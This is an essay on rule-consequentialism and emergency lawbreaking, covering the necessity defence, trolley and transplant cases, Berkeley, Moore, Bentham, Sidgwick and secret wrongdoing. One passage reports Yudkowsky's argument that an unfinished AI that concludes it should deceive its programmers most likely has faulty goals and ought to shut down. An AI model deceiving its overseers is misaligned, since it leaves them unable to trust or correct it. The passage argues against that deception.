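# Breaking the law in an emergency: the rule-consequentialist view and the effect on trust in rules

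## The question and the cases that test it

Laws and moral rules forbid stealing, trespass, dangerous driving and killing, and it is almost always best to keep them. Occasionally, keeping a rule would lead to something much worse than breaking it, and philosophers and lawyers have argued for centuries about what a person may do then. Many legal systems allow for such emergencies through a necessity defence, which a defendant can raise after breaking the law to avoid a greater and imminent harm. But other people depend on the rules. An owner leaves a cabin unguarded all winter, and a patient goes to a clinic for a check-up, partly because each trusts strangers to keep certain rules even when breaking them would be useful. Breaking a rule may weaken that trust even when there are excellent reasons for doing so.

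Rule-consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows the rules that have the best results. They hold that a person may break a law in an emergency only if the best public code of rules would allow it.

### Four cases

A driver has a passenger who will die unless she reaches a hospital within minutes, and no ambulance can come in time. The driver goes far over the speed limit and runs a red light, which puts other road users at some risk. Thomas Morawetz uses a very similar example to explain the necessity defence in his encyclopedia article *Justification*. Real cases are less clear-cut. *Phil Williams defends acquitted mercy dash motorist* (2012), from the barristers' chambers No5, describes an English driver, Mr Pipe, who took a 14-year-old footballer to hospital after waiting more than half an hour for an ambulance. The boy was screaming with pain from a serious ligament injury, but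 his life was not in danger. Mr Pipe was acquitted, and the judge said the magistrates had been wrong to think that a plea of necessity had to fail. The test case uses a dying passenger so that there is no doubt about whether the emergency is serious enough.

In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Joel Feinberg (1977) describes a hiker whose life is threatened by an unexpected blizzard in high mountain country. The hiker finds an empty cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter and plainly somebody's private property. He smashes a window, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the owner's wooden furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the hiker was surely justified in doing all of this.

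In the next case, from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985), a trolley is running towards five workmen on the track. Its brakes have failed and its driver has fainted. A passer-by is standing next to a switch that would send the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one workman instead. None of the six can get out of the way in time. Thomson adapted the case from an example of Philippa Foot's in which the trolley's driver makes the choice. Thomson gave the choice to a bystander, a private person with no official responsibility for the trolley or anyone near it, and felt that the bystander may throw the switch. The legal scholar George Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, denies that anyone acting in a private capacity may ever intentionally kill an innocent person to save a greater number.

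The surgeon's case also comes from Thomson's article. Five patients will die today without transplants. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he will give up his organs, and he refuses. The surgeon could kill him anyway and save all five. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon must not, although one death would save five, as at the switch. Rights theorists try to explain the difference by how each rescue uses the person who dies.

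The four cases make a good test together because they call for opposite verdicts. Most people would find an account of emergencies absurdly rigid if it condemned the driver and the hiker, and they would be horrified if it let the surgeon go ahead.

### Emergency and protest

The hiker does not object to the law of trespass, and may want strangers kept out of his own house. The driver, likewise, can think the speed limit is right and hope that everyone else observes it. They differ from people who break a law because they think some law or policy is unjust. John Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent, conscientious and political act against the law, usually intended to change the law or the government's policies. Someone who acts in this way appeals to the majority's sense of justice, whereas the driver is not trying to address anyone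 and would be content to go unnoticed.

The purpose of the act distinguishes civil disobedience from emergency lawbreaking better than the lawbreaker's opinion of the law being broken does. Rawls allowed that protesters may break a law they do not object to, such as a traffic ordinance, and sometimes they have little choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* points out that a same-sex couple cannot protest against a ban on same-sex marriage by marrying in defiance of it. So a protester who blocks a road and a driver who speeds to a hospital may both accept the traffic code, but the protester breaks it to send a message about something else, while the driver breaks it to prevent a death.

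Lawyers draw much the same line. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302*, defendants can't use the state's necessity defence merely because they thought it immoral or unwise to comply with a law, since courts should give great weight to the legislature's decision to make the conduct a crime. The commentary adds that legislators are unlikely to want blind obedience in an emergency, and gives the example of someone who drives at night without proper lights to fetch help for a fire. Morawetz mentions opponents of abortion who pleaded necessity after trespassing at clinics or killing doctors and nurses. Courts generally refuse to hear the defence when weighing the harms depends on such a political or moral controversy.

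From here on, this report covers people who accept the law but break it in an emergency. The problem of trust is awkward for them because they want the rule to survive. If breaking it weakens other people's reliance on it, they have done harm by their own standards.

### Right, lawful, blameless

Asking whether the driver "was justified" may mean asking whether speeding was morally right, whether the law should permit it, or whether anybody should blame or punish the driver. These questions can have different answers. A legislature might sensibly keep a speed limit without exceptions, because the police cannot check every story about a dying passenger, even though this driver did the right thing. A court might show mercy to a driver who panicked and did the wrong thing. John Stuart Mill tied the moral question closely to blame. He thought that calling an act wrong implies that the person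 ought to suffer for it somehow, if only through a bad conscience. Even on his account, a person can act wrongly without deserving a criminal conviction.

The distinction between a justification and an excuse helps to keep these questions apart. A justified act was right, or at least permitted, while an excused act was wrong but the person does not deserve blame or punishment for it. According to J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but does not accept full responsibility, or perhaps any. Feinberg's hiker offers a justification, because he broke the window on purpose and thinks that was the right thing to do.

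Suppose the hiker is mistaken. Any sensible person would think the storm lethal, but it is about to blow over, and he would have come to no harm outside. In *Justification as Excuse Plus*, James Edwards (2025) holds that an act is justified only if there is a reason for it that the reasons against it do not defeat, and that this reason must come from the facts, whatever the agent believes. The mistaken hiker had no such reason, so his act was not justified. But Edwards holds that an excuse depends on whether the agent was at fault, and the hiker is excused because he responded sensibly to the weather he could see.

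In the reverse case, a thief breaks into the cabin to steal whisky, and so happens to be indoors when a blizzard strikes that would have killed him. The blizzard was a good reason to break in, but he didn't know about it. Some theorists would have to call the break-in justified, since they ask only whether an undefeated reason existed. Edwards explores a more demanding view, on which a person is justified only if he would still have had an excuse without that reason. The thief would have had no excuse, so on this view he was not justified. The view also allows a criminal court to reach its verdict without deciding whether a defendant was justified or merely excused, because anyone who fails the test for an excuse also fails the test for a justification.

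Legal usage does not follow these lines exactly. The Model Penal Code, a template for many American criminal statutes, treats conduct as justifiable when the actor *believes* it necessary to avoid a greater evil. The sensible but mistaken hiker could therefore plead necessity, which lawyers generally class as a justification. Mitchell Berman (2003), in *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality*, argues that theorists have confused matters by reading a moral theory into the legal terms. On his account, a justified act in criminal law is simply not a crime, whereas an excused defendant has committed a crime for which the state may not punish him. The label can still matter in practice, both to the defendant and to a helper, such as a companion who boosts the hiker through the window. Morawetz notes that people who help with a justified act are free of legal blame, while an excuse is personal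 and does not protect a helper.

A person who is fully justified in breaking a rule may still owe something afterwards. Feinberg borrowed from Thomson a distinction between *infringing* a right, which means acting against it, and *violating* it, which means doing so wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's property right without violating it. Feinberg's evidence is that people would expect the hiker to be grateful, to feel some regret about the damage and, above all, to pay for the food, the window and the furniture. If the owner's right did not apply during the storm, Feinberg argued, the hiker could hardly have a duty to compensate him, and any payment would be charity. Christie rejects the premise that the hiker owes compensation. He thinks that a person who destroys property to save a human life owes none, and that the weight of legal authority is on his side. Both can agree that the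 hiker was right to break in, but they disagree about who should bear the cost. This affects trust, since an owner who can count on payment has less to fear from emergency break-ins.

### Judging the act and judging the rule

Consequentialists hold that the goodness of consequences ultimately settles moral questions, but they disagree about whether to assess the consequences of acts or of rules. Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong if some available alternative would have better consequences. Rule-consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected consequences. This ideal code need not match the law or the morality of any actual society. The expected value of a code is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability on a reasonable reading of the evidence.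 A code with a nine in ten chance of producing 10 units of good and a one in ten chance of producing 50 units of harm has an expected value of 9 − 5, or 4.

Act-consequentialists and rule-consequentialists can both approve of the driver. They disagree when breaking a rule once would do slightly more good than any alternative, but a code that allowed such breaches would have worse results than one that forbade them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives the example of a murder that is not wrong by the act-consequentialist standard, because it produces slightly more good than anything else the killer could have done.

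Most act-consequentialists separate a *criterion* of right action, which settles what makes an act right or wrong, from a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism compares this to golf, where the ball obeys the laws of physics although the golfer calculates no forces before swinging. Act-consequentialists usually advise people to follow familiar rules, such as not stealing and not harming the innocent, rather than calculate consequences at every red light. People often lack the information to work out consequences, and getting it may take more time and effort than the decision is worth. They also make mistakes, especially in a hurry or when their own interests are involved. And if everyone knew that everyone else was calculating, people might stop trusting one another, though philosophers dispute how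 far that would go.

Emergencies usually involve hurry and personal interest. A driver with a dying child in the back seat is badly placed to weigh the risk to a stranger at the next junction. So there is a case for following rules even when breaking one is most likely to do good. An act-consequentialist who accepts that case must also accept the odd result that a person can faithfully follow the recommended procedure and still act wrongly. Brad Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, sees a potential problem in giving rules the main role in deciding what to do but no role in determining what is right. Rule-consequentialists use rules both to decide what to do and to determine what is right.

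Anyone weighing consequences also has to decide how far to look. If a starving man steals a loaf, the direct results are that he lives and the baker loses the price of some bread. But if word gets round, others may steal when they are merely hungry, bakers may start locking up their stock, and respect for the law may fall a little. These are second-order effects, meaning effects of a violation beyond its direct results, such as fear, imitation, precedent and lost trust. Morawetz reports that critics of the necessity defence have used this example to complain that nobody has made clear whether the effect on general respect for law should be counted.

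Philosophers sometimes design cases to exclude second-order effects. In the Stanford entry's version of the surgeon's case, the source of the organs will stay secret, nobody will catch the surgeon, and the surgeon has good reason to be confident of this, so no patient will avoid hospitals out of fear. Anyone who still thinks the killing is wrong needs an objection that does not depend on that fear.

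Philosophers explain these judgements in four competing ways. Defenders of the strict view hold that a person must keep the rule even in an emergency. Act-consequentialists judge each case separately and allow the breach whenever its total consequences, including lost trust, are better than those of keeping the rule. Rule-consequentialists allow the breach when the ideal code does, and they expect that code to contain a disaster clause, a rule that permits or requires people to break other rules when nothing else will prevent a disaster. Those who start from individual rights hold that nobody may do certain things to one person for the sake of others, at least until the harm at stake passes a very high threshold.

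## The strict view that the rule holds even in an emergency

Some people refuse to make exceptions because they think certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Others accept that breaking a rule will occasionally do more good than keeping it, but they think people who allow themselves exceptions will do more harm than good in the long run, so nobody should make exceptions.

### Framing a rule and following it

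In *Passive Obedience* (1712), the Irish philosopher George Berkeley argued against the idea that subjects may resist their government when the public good plainly requires it. The book grew out of three talks he gave to students in the chapel of Trinity College, Dublin. Berkeley started from a Bible passage but promised to argue only from reason.

Berkeley thought that a good God must want the well-being of all people in every nation and age, and he considered two ways people might promote it. Each person could do whatever seemed best for the public on each occasion, or everyone could keep to fixed rules that would promote well-being if all observed them. He thought the case-by-case method was hopeless, for much the same reasons that act-consequentialists now give for not calculating at every red light. People know too little about the effects of their acts and have too little time to work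 them out, and it is far easier to tell whether an act breaks a rule.

Berkeley also objected that people could not judge one another's conduct if each person's duty were to do what he privately thought best. An onlooker could not tell whether a particular perjury was a crime, since the perjurer might have thought it best to lie. Each man's rule would be "buried in his own breast, invisible to all but himself". Berkeley's objection was about judging conduct, but it readily suggests the further worry that nobody could rely on anyone else's conduct.

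Berkeley held that people should choose rules by looking to the good of mankind, but that in daily life their practice "must be always shaped immediately by the rule". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this passage and calls him arguably the first rule-consequentialist. He was stricter than most later rule-consequentialists. He argued that if people may break a rule whenever the public good seems to require it, they are back to following their own judgement, and the rule exists only in words. He also regarded benevolence as a passion that people must restrain like any other, and as more dangerous than the rest because it looks like goodness.

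Berkeley held that positive duties leave room for discretion but that prohibitions bind always and everywhere, even when breaking one would prevent the greatest evil that can befall people in this life. He reasoned that a person can obey every prohibition at once by doing nothing, whereas nobody can perform every positive duty at once, because there are too many and they sometimes conflict. This shows that prohibitions never conflict with one another, but not that a prohibition must win when it conflicts with a duty to help.

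Berkeley also drew support from the laws of nature. If a prince on whose life a kingdom's welfare depended fell over a precipice, nobody would expect God to suspend gravity to save him. Berkeley thought that God lets the laws of nature run, although they cause famines and earthquakes, because there would be chaos without such steadiness, and that people should imitate him. Even without the theology, the comparison makes a point about reliance, since builders depend on gravity never lapsing. But people can also rely on a rule with a known exception, as drivers do when they trust green lights even though they know that ambulances go through red ones.

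### The tyrant

Berkeley had to show that the ban on rebellion belonged with the bans on perjury and theft. He argued that peace and order depend on government, that every society has a government, and that few subjects have the leisure or knowledge to judge when resistance would do more good than harm. People disagree about what is good for their country, just as they see its landscape differently from different hills. Berkeley concluded that society would fall apart if each subject obeyed only when he thought it served the public good.

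The obvious objection is that this leaves people helpless under a monstrous ruler. Berkeley replied that the misery under a tyrant comes from the tyrant's cruelty and greed, and only accidentally from the rule against rebellion. He doubted that the rule encouraged tyranny, because a ruler who breaks moral rules every day can hardly be sure that his desperate subjects will keep this one. He also argued that a weak revolt makes the government crueller and a strong one means civil war, so rebellion is certain to increase the public's suffering for a time and may not reduce it later.

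Berkeley then considered the hardest case, in which the oppression is unbearable and deliverance is certain. He asked whether subjects may rebel even then and answered, "By no means." He thought a queen's adultery would still be a sin even if it supplied an heir and saved the kingdom from foreign conquest. His arguments about ignorance and risk no longer apply once deliverance is certain, and his remaining arguments are mostly religious. He held that a rule binds because God has decreed it, that its usefulness is only how people discover the decree, and that the next life will make up for innocent suffering in this one. Someone who rejects those beliefs can reply only that nobody is ever certain of deliverance, which is a weaker claim.

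He did offer some protection against the worst rulers by holding that officials must refuse to carry out decrees that contradict God's laws. He suggested that teaching officials this might protect a nation as well as preaching resistance would. He also thought it unlikely that sane rulers would set out to destroy their own people. Several twentieth-century governments did so, and many officials willingly helped them.

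Berkeley held that subjects need not submit to usurpers, or to madmen who have got hold of supreme power, but he denied that these were exceptions to the duty to submit. He distinguished between *defining* a duty and *suspending* it. A careful moralist defines the duty not to kill by replacing "kill" with "murder", because "Do not kill" would condemn soldiers in battle and people defending themselves. Suspending a duty means setting it aside on some occasion because keeping it would do harm, and Berkeley never allowed that for a prohibition. This distinction is important when the strict view is applied to ordinary emergencies.

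### The odds of a real exception

The English philosopher G. E. Moore came to a similar conclusion without relying on God. Moore (1903), in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, accepted that breaking an established rule will probably be the best thing to do in some cases. He also denied that any moral law is self-evident, so he could not argue that people simply see that stealing is wrong. He instead defended strictness with an argument about probability.

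If keeping a rule is best in the great majority of cases, it is probably best in any particular case. A person who wants to break the rule has only his own judgement that his case is different. He knows little about what effects his action will have or how valuable they will be, and he is usually biased, because the question tends to come up when he badly wants something he could get by breaking the rule. Moore concluded that although some cases really are exceptions, "we can never know which those cases are", and so people should never break the rule.

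Suppose, to illustrate the argument, that a person considers breaking a rule on 1,000 occasions, that breaking it would be best on only 10 of them, and that his judgement is right nine times in ten. He will correctly recognise 9 of the 10 real exceptions, but he will also misjudge a tenth of the other 990 occasions, which gives 99 false alarms. If he breaks the rule whenever he feels sure that he has found an exception, he will therefore be wrong in 99 cases out of 108, or eleven in twelve, even though his judgement is quite good.

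The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If he mistakes an ordinary case for an exception only once in a thousand, he will have about one false alarm and 9 correct judgements, so he will be right about nine times in ten when he judges a case to be an exception. Moore needed to show that people's judgement is always so poor that they do better by following the rule. That is plausible for a politician wondering whether a lie will benefit the country, but much less so for someone caught in a blizzard.

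Moore had a second argument for cases in which someone *can* see that breaking the rule is best. Other people will notice the act's resemblance to ordinary crimes but overlook the circumstances that justified it, so a right act will tend to encourage wrong ones. The person who did it will also find it easier to approve of similar acts later. Moore even thought it good to punish someone whose act was right in his own case but generally wrong, because relaxing a penalty influences people more than an example does. On this view, a court might be right to fine the driver from the first section even if he did the right thing.

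Moore recommended strict conformity only for rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. He thought it very doubtful that one person does any good by not stealing where most people steal. He also noted that many rules people treat as universal are useful only because of temporary conditions. His strict view therefore covers fewer rules than it first appears to. He later gave up some of this strictness as he changed his mind about the importance of rules. *G. E. Moore and J. M. Keynes*, an essay on the history of economics, traces John Maynard Keynes's part in this change.

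Berkeley thought the exceptional act is wrong because it breaks the rule. Moore accepted that the act might well have the best results, but thought it wrong because the agent can't know this. His view is therefore a strict version of the act-consequentialist advice to follow rules when deciding what to do.

### Distrusting one's own reasons

Moore mentioned bias in passing, but the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky based his whole case on it. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggested that people have evolved to do some selfish things for reasons they sincerely believe are public-spirited. In his example, a young revolutionary honestly thinks the tribe will be better off with him in charge. Once he has power, he begins to abuse it, as his ancestors did, although he never planned to. His honesty doesn't prevent this, because the bias has already shaped how he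 sees the situation.

Yudkowsky called this running on "corrupted hardware". If people's brains tend to make seizing power look noble, its apparent nobility is poor evidence that it would help anyone else. So he proposed that people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, *even when doing so would benefit the tribe*. He chose that wording deliberately, because if the rule forbade only what "seems" beneficial, people would answer that in their case the benefit was real.

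His evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the argument does not depend on all of it. It is enough that people who talk themselves into serious crimes for the public good are usually wrong and feel just as sure as the few who are right.

Philosophers test such rules with cases like the trolley problem. Yudkowsky discussed a version in which the only way to save five people is to push one innocent person in front of a train, and everyone knows for certain that it will work. He replied that a human being cannot have that certainty, because human judgement is untrustworthy on this kind of question. He argued that it would be right to kill the one in a society of AIs with no tendency to be corrupted by power, but that a human being should refuse to draw the same conclusion about himself. Yudkowsky then admitted that this reply seemed to him like a dodge. People are forced to make such choices,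 he wrote, and every society with a legal system accepts that it will jail some innocent people in order to catch the guilty.

He limited the rule to humans because he did not think killing one to save five was wrong in itself. The rule corrects a fault that evolved in humans, and he saw no reason why a well-designed AI should have the same fault. He also imagined creatures with the opposite bias, who exaggerate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves. They would need the opposite rule, or they might refuse to breathe for fear of using up somebody else's oxygen. An AI living among humans would still have to consider what people might learn from its example.

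Later that month, in *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to an unfinished AI. He argued that if such an AI concluded that it ought to deceive its programmers, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in its goals, so it should shut down without reconsidering. His restriction to humans is therefore really a restriction to minds that have reason to distrust their own conclusions, including an unfinished AI.

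Yudkowsky's second reason for strictness in the same post is that some acts occasionally go disastrously wrong in ways the agent never considered. He compared these acts to lottery tickets. Every draw has a winning ticket, but nobody can tell beforehand which one to buy. He also rejected the objection that a clever person could allow for bias and hidden risks, then rob the bank if the calculation still favoured it. He answered that bias can affect the second calculation as easily as the first, and that the moment of temptation is the worst time to decide whether one has outgrown one's principles. He also noticed that people who revise their ethics nearly always make them more lenient.

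Yet Yudkowsky did not commit to a rule without exceptions. One of his sample rules was never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, and he then described a wartime case that broke it. Norwegian saboteurs planned to sink a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's atomic research. The ferry's watchman discovered them and agreed to keep quiet, and they left without warning him. Eighteen people died in the sinking. Yudkowsky thought Germany would very likely not have built a bomb even without the sabotage, but he could not "say a word against" what the saboteurs did. He wrote that he did not know whether he could endorse a rule that held in every possible state of knowledge.

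Yudkowsky has since written about lawbreaking in what he regards as the greatest emergency, the threat from superhuman AI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written after someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he argued that such AI would probably kill everyone, but that unlawful violence against AI companies would still be wrong-headed, mainly because it would not work. Other companies and researchers would carry on, and the violence would discredit the people trying to stop them. He wanted an international ban backed by force, because people can learn what a law requires and avoid its penalties, whereas they cannot predict what a vigilante will do. This argument does not depend on any special distrust of one's own reasoning, since an act that will not prevent the disaster cannot qualify as an emergency exception.

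### The driver and the hiker

The strict view looks absurd in the cases of the driver and the hiker, and critics call it rule-worship. Berkeley counted "do not steal" among the unalterable rules, and he denied that anyone has a duty to save his own life that could override one. The hiker caught in the blizzard must therefore freeze to death beside an empty cabin, and the driver must wait at a red light while his passenger dies.

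Berkeley defines a loyal subject as one who either does what the law orders or, if reason or conscience forbids that, patiently accepts the penalty. By this definition, a driver who speeds to the hospital and then pays the fine has not rebelled. But this defense covers only rules that get their force from the state. Berkeley thought theft also broke a moral law, so the hiker could not make up for it by accepting a punishment. Even the driver is not fully excused, since Berkeley also held that the law of nature forbids acts that may endanger anyone's life.

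A better reply for the hiker uses the distinction between defining a duty and suspending it. Just as "kill" was too broad a word for what morality forbids, "steal" may be too broad if it covers someone who takes shelter from a deadly storm and means to pay for the damage. The exception would then be part of the rule, and everyone could know it in advance. Berkeley would insist that the exception describe a definite kind of case, and not let people break in whenever that would do more good. But a defender of the strict view who accepts enough such exceptions will end up close to rule-consequentialism, with a list of particular emergencies instead of a general disaster clause.

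Defenders of the strict view can also say that the examples are unfair, because they stipulate facts that real people have to guess. The case of Mr Pipe gives this objection some support, since many drivers in his position would have wrongly thought that the injured boy might die. But this is a reason to be careful about what counts as an emergency, and people can see that someone is bleeding to death without being experts.

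Yudkowsky's reasons also don't apply very well here. The driver gains no power by speeding. The hiker has a strong personal interest in breaking in, but someone without that interest would judge the snow to be just as deep. Distrusting one's own reasoning makes more sense for crimes like fraud, where the criminal benefits immediately but the public benefit is distant. The founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had supported the effective altruism movement with large donations. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, members of the movement linked to Yudkowsky's 2008 post in essays condemning fraud for good causes.

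The hiker's case also shows a gap in Moore's argument. Moore asked whether a person is more likely to be right by keeping the rule or by trusting his own judgement, but he did not ask how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the hiker has only a one in twelve chance of dying in the storm if he stays outside. If he breaks in, he will probably have ruined a window and some furniture for nothing. Breaking in is still plainly the better choice unless his example would do a great deal of harm, and it is hard to believe that other walkers would start smashing windows in fine weather because he did so in a blizzard. For the surgeon, wrongly breaking the rule is the worse mistake, because it would kill a healthy patient and might frighten others away from hospitals.

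## The case-by-case view that counts every consequence, including lost trust

Act-consequentialists say the surgeon's act is wrong mainly because it would make people afraid of hospitals. They judge an act by all its consequences, including indirect ones, so their verdict on breaking the law in an emergency can depend on how much trust the violation destroys and whether anybody finds out.

### Alarm and danger

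The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham explained how to count these effects in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He divided the harm an act does, which he called its mischief, into two parts. The primary mischief falls on particular people, such as the victim and his family. The secondary mischief spreads from there to the whole community, or to a large group whose members nobody could list in advance.

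Bentham's example is a highway robbery. The victim loses his money and fears a beating. His creditor and his son, who each expected some of the money, go without, and the victim has to ask his father for help. Bentham called all of this the *primary mischief*. Then newspapers report the robbery, and people who use the road begin to worry, which he called the *alarm*. He thought they were also more likely to be robbed than before, and he called this extra risk the *danger*.

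One robbery makes another more likely, though Bentham accepted that it gives nobody a new motive, since the next robber wants his own loot either way. It may put the idea into somebody's head or make the crime look easy. It also weakens the fear of punishment, because each robber who escapes makes punishment seem less certain, at least until the courts punish him. And it weakens shame, because each robber plainly does not condemn robbery, so the next one expects less disapproval.

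Alarm and danger can occur separately. People may be alarmed by a false rumour of robbery, or be in danger from a gang they have never heard of. Bentham thought that tax evasion also causes no alarm, because it has no visible victim. He admitted that the government might provide the same services without one person's small payment, but he still counted evasion as harmful because the courts and the army would collapse if everyone stopped paying. This is an early use of universalisation, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone in a similar position felt free to do it.

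Bentham's method gives a sensible answer about the hiker. The owner loses a window, some food and some furniture. Other owners have little reason to worry about a break-in that only a blizzard could prompt, particularly if the hiker pays. Other hikers may follow his example, but those who do so in a blizzard will probably be saving their own lives. Imitation counts against an act only if the imitators do more harm than good. Harmful imitation is a bigger worry in the driver's case, since people may speed to hospital with passengers who could safely have waited, but it is hard to believe that the harm from his example would outweigh the life he saves.

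The surgeon would cause far more alarm, because nearly everyone needs a hospital eventually, whereas a nervous traveller can take another road. Bentham described alarm as a kind of pain, but frightened people also change what they do, and patients who stay away from hospitals may die of illnesses that doctors could have cured. Other surgeons with dying patients might also copy the killing. An act-consequentialist can therefore agree that five deaths are worse than one and still condemn the surgeon if people are likely to find out.

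### When the risk of discovery is too high

A simple calculation shows how likely discovery has to be. The numbers here are only illustrative. The surgeon kills one person and saves five, which is a net gain of four lives. Suppose that if the killing came to light, D people would die because they avoided hospitals. If the chance of discovery is p, the expected cost in lost trust is p × D lives, and the expected gain from the killing is

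4 − pD.

The killing does more harm than good when p, the chance of discovery, is greater than 4/D, where D is the number of lives lost if it is discovered. If D is 400, the surgeon must not go ahead when the chance of discovery is above 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, the expected loss is eight lives, twice the four that the killing would gain. If D were only 40, the surgeon could accept a risk of up to 10 per cent.

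More realistic assumptions make the killing harder to defend. If each transplant had only an 80 per cent chance of success, the net gain would fall to three lives, and the limit would fall from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. A surgeon who badly wants to save his patients may also underestimate the risk that a nurse or a relative will become suspicious. Hooker argues more generally that the discovery of a broken rule often does so much harm that breaking the rule has a negative expected value even if discovery is unlikely.

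But the argument from trust fails when there is no chance of discovery. In that case pD is zero, whether D is 400 or four million, and the surgeon still gains four lives.

Surgeons don't need to be certain of secrecy, because if D is 400, any risk of discovery below 1 per cent is low enough. Small secret violations are also common in ordinary life. In Hooker's example, your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, but everybody who might have noticed was elsewhere, and the truth will annoy her and create tension between you. If a lie has slightly higher expected value than the truth, act-consequentialists must say that lying is right. Most people would think that the low risk of being caught does nothing to justify the lie.

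### Sidgwick on secrecy

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, accepted that secrecy could make a difference to what is right. He was a utilitarian, a consequentialist who judges consequences by how much happiness or well-being they contain. He began with exceptions that anyone may claim. Suppose someone asks a voter how he voted in a secret ballot, and the voter lies. The voter can argue that it is better for the questioner not to know, and that general distrust of such answers only helps keep the ballot secret. These reasons apply to every voter, so he is really proposing a more complicated rule about lying, which he would be glad for everyone to follow. The hiker can defend himself in the same way.

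Someone might instead want nearly everyone else to keep a rule, but think it right to break it himself because few others will. Sidgwick thought this could be a good argument. An army marching across a bridge may bring it down, but nobody would say that a single traveller tends to destroy it. This casts doubt on Bentham's reasoning about taxes, which inferred that one person's refusal to pay is harmful because everyone's refusal would be. Sidgwick also pointed out that it is acceptable for people to choose celibacy, since there is no risk that too many will, even though it would be a disaster if everyone did.

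Yet Sidgwick saw that lying differs from celibacy, because people want to marry whether or not they think celibacy is permissible, while their reluctance to lie depends on believing that lying is wrong. That reluctance would fade if everyone agreed that people may lie when they like. In a society of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could excuse a lie by saying that others in the same position would tell the truth, because the others would reason the same way. The excuse works only for someone who lives among people with a stricter morality than his own. Even then, Sidgwick thought, a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that approving of such an act would do no harm on the whole.

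Sidgwick concluded that it might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, or even to recommend in private. He thought it useful that most people reject this idea, because social disapproval can't restrain acts that nobody knows about, and hiding things usually damages a person's habit of telling the truth. So he suggested that utilitarians should keep quiet about the idea, and that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric." An esoteric morality is one that only some people should accept. Cholbi's *What's wrong with esoteric morality* more exactly defines a theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it in their decisions.

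Sidgwick found a similar split in common opinion about rebellion. People think that rebellions are sometimes morally necessary, but also that governments should always resist them and severely punish the leaders of those that fail, since otherwise people would rebel without good reason. A rebel may therefore do the right thing even though everyone else does well to condemn him. Berkeley avoided this awkward result by condemning every rebel.

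### The secret transplant

In their 2010 paper *Secrecy in consequentialism*, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick against critics such as Bernard Williams. Williams had called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes their discussion of the surgeon at length in *Singer and the Noble Lie*.

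In de Lazari-Radek and Singer's version, a surgeon is about to perform a delicate brain operation on a patient whose organs could save four other people in the hospital. She is skilled enough to expect the operation to succeed, but patients sometimes die in operations like this, so nobody would suspect her if this one did. She knows nothing else about the five people that might favour one over another. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that she ought to kill the patient. They think the killing is one of the rare acts that are right only if the agent can expect perfect secrecy, and that this is the only reason it seems unacceptable. They add that nobody should recommend it to others.

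Their explanation of why people recoil may be partly right. People learn their moral reactions from ordinary life, where secrets often come out, and they may find it hard to imagine a killing with no risk of discovery. But many people still object even when they accept that nobody will ever know. They object to what the surgeon does to the patient, so further assurances about the hospital's reputation will not answer them.

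Keeping the killing secret may not be enough to protect trust either. If patients learn that surgeons believe it is right to kill whenever nobody will find out, they will have a reason to avoid hospitals even if no killing is ever discovered, since any death on the operating table might have been deliberate. The surgeon therefore needs to hide her principles as well as her act. Sidgwick seems to have understood this, since he wanted to keep the doctrine itself secret. De Lazari-Radek and Singer published theirs, but in a philosophy journal, so few patients are likely to learn of it.

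Caplan's reaction to Singer shows how this kind of distrust can arise. Singer was famous for arguing that well-off people should give away all their surplus wealth, but in a debate with Caplan he suggested giving roughly a tenth of income. Caplan concluded that Singer was almost certainly pretending to be moderate because it would do more good. That goes beyond the evidence, since Singer may have changed his mind or only his emphasis. He had also been open about the general idea. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, a handout for students, quotes a 2002 book in which Singer says that people ought to advocate a less demanding morality if advocating a more demanding one would have worse results. But a listener who knows that Singer thinks this can no longer be sure that he is recommending what he really believes, so he has lost some of his audience's trust even though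 no one has caught him in a lie.

### Hooker's reply from publicity

Hooker rejects all secret exceptions. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), a direct reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, he defends the publicity condition, which requires a moral rule to be one that people could openly teach, know and use to justify their conduct to one another. A rule that let surgeons kill when nobody would find out fails this test because teaching it would frighten patients, so on Hooker's view a surgeon may not rely on it.

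Act-consequentialists can ask why they should accept the publicity condition. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes three versions. The weakest rules out any theory that might require everyone not to believe it, and a stricter one rules out any theory that might require even one person not to believe it. The strictest, which comes from Rawls, requires that everyone be able to accept a theory's principles and openly acknowledge this to one another. Eggleston argues that even the most plausible version demands too much and begs the question against act-consequentialists.

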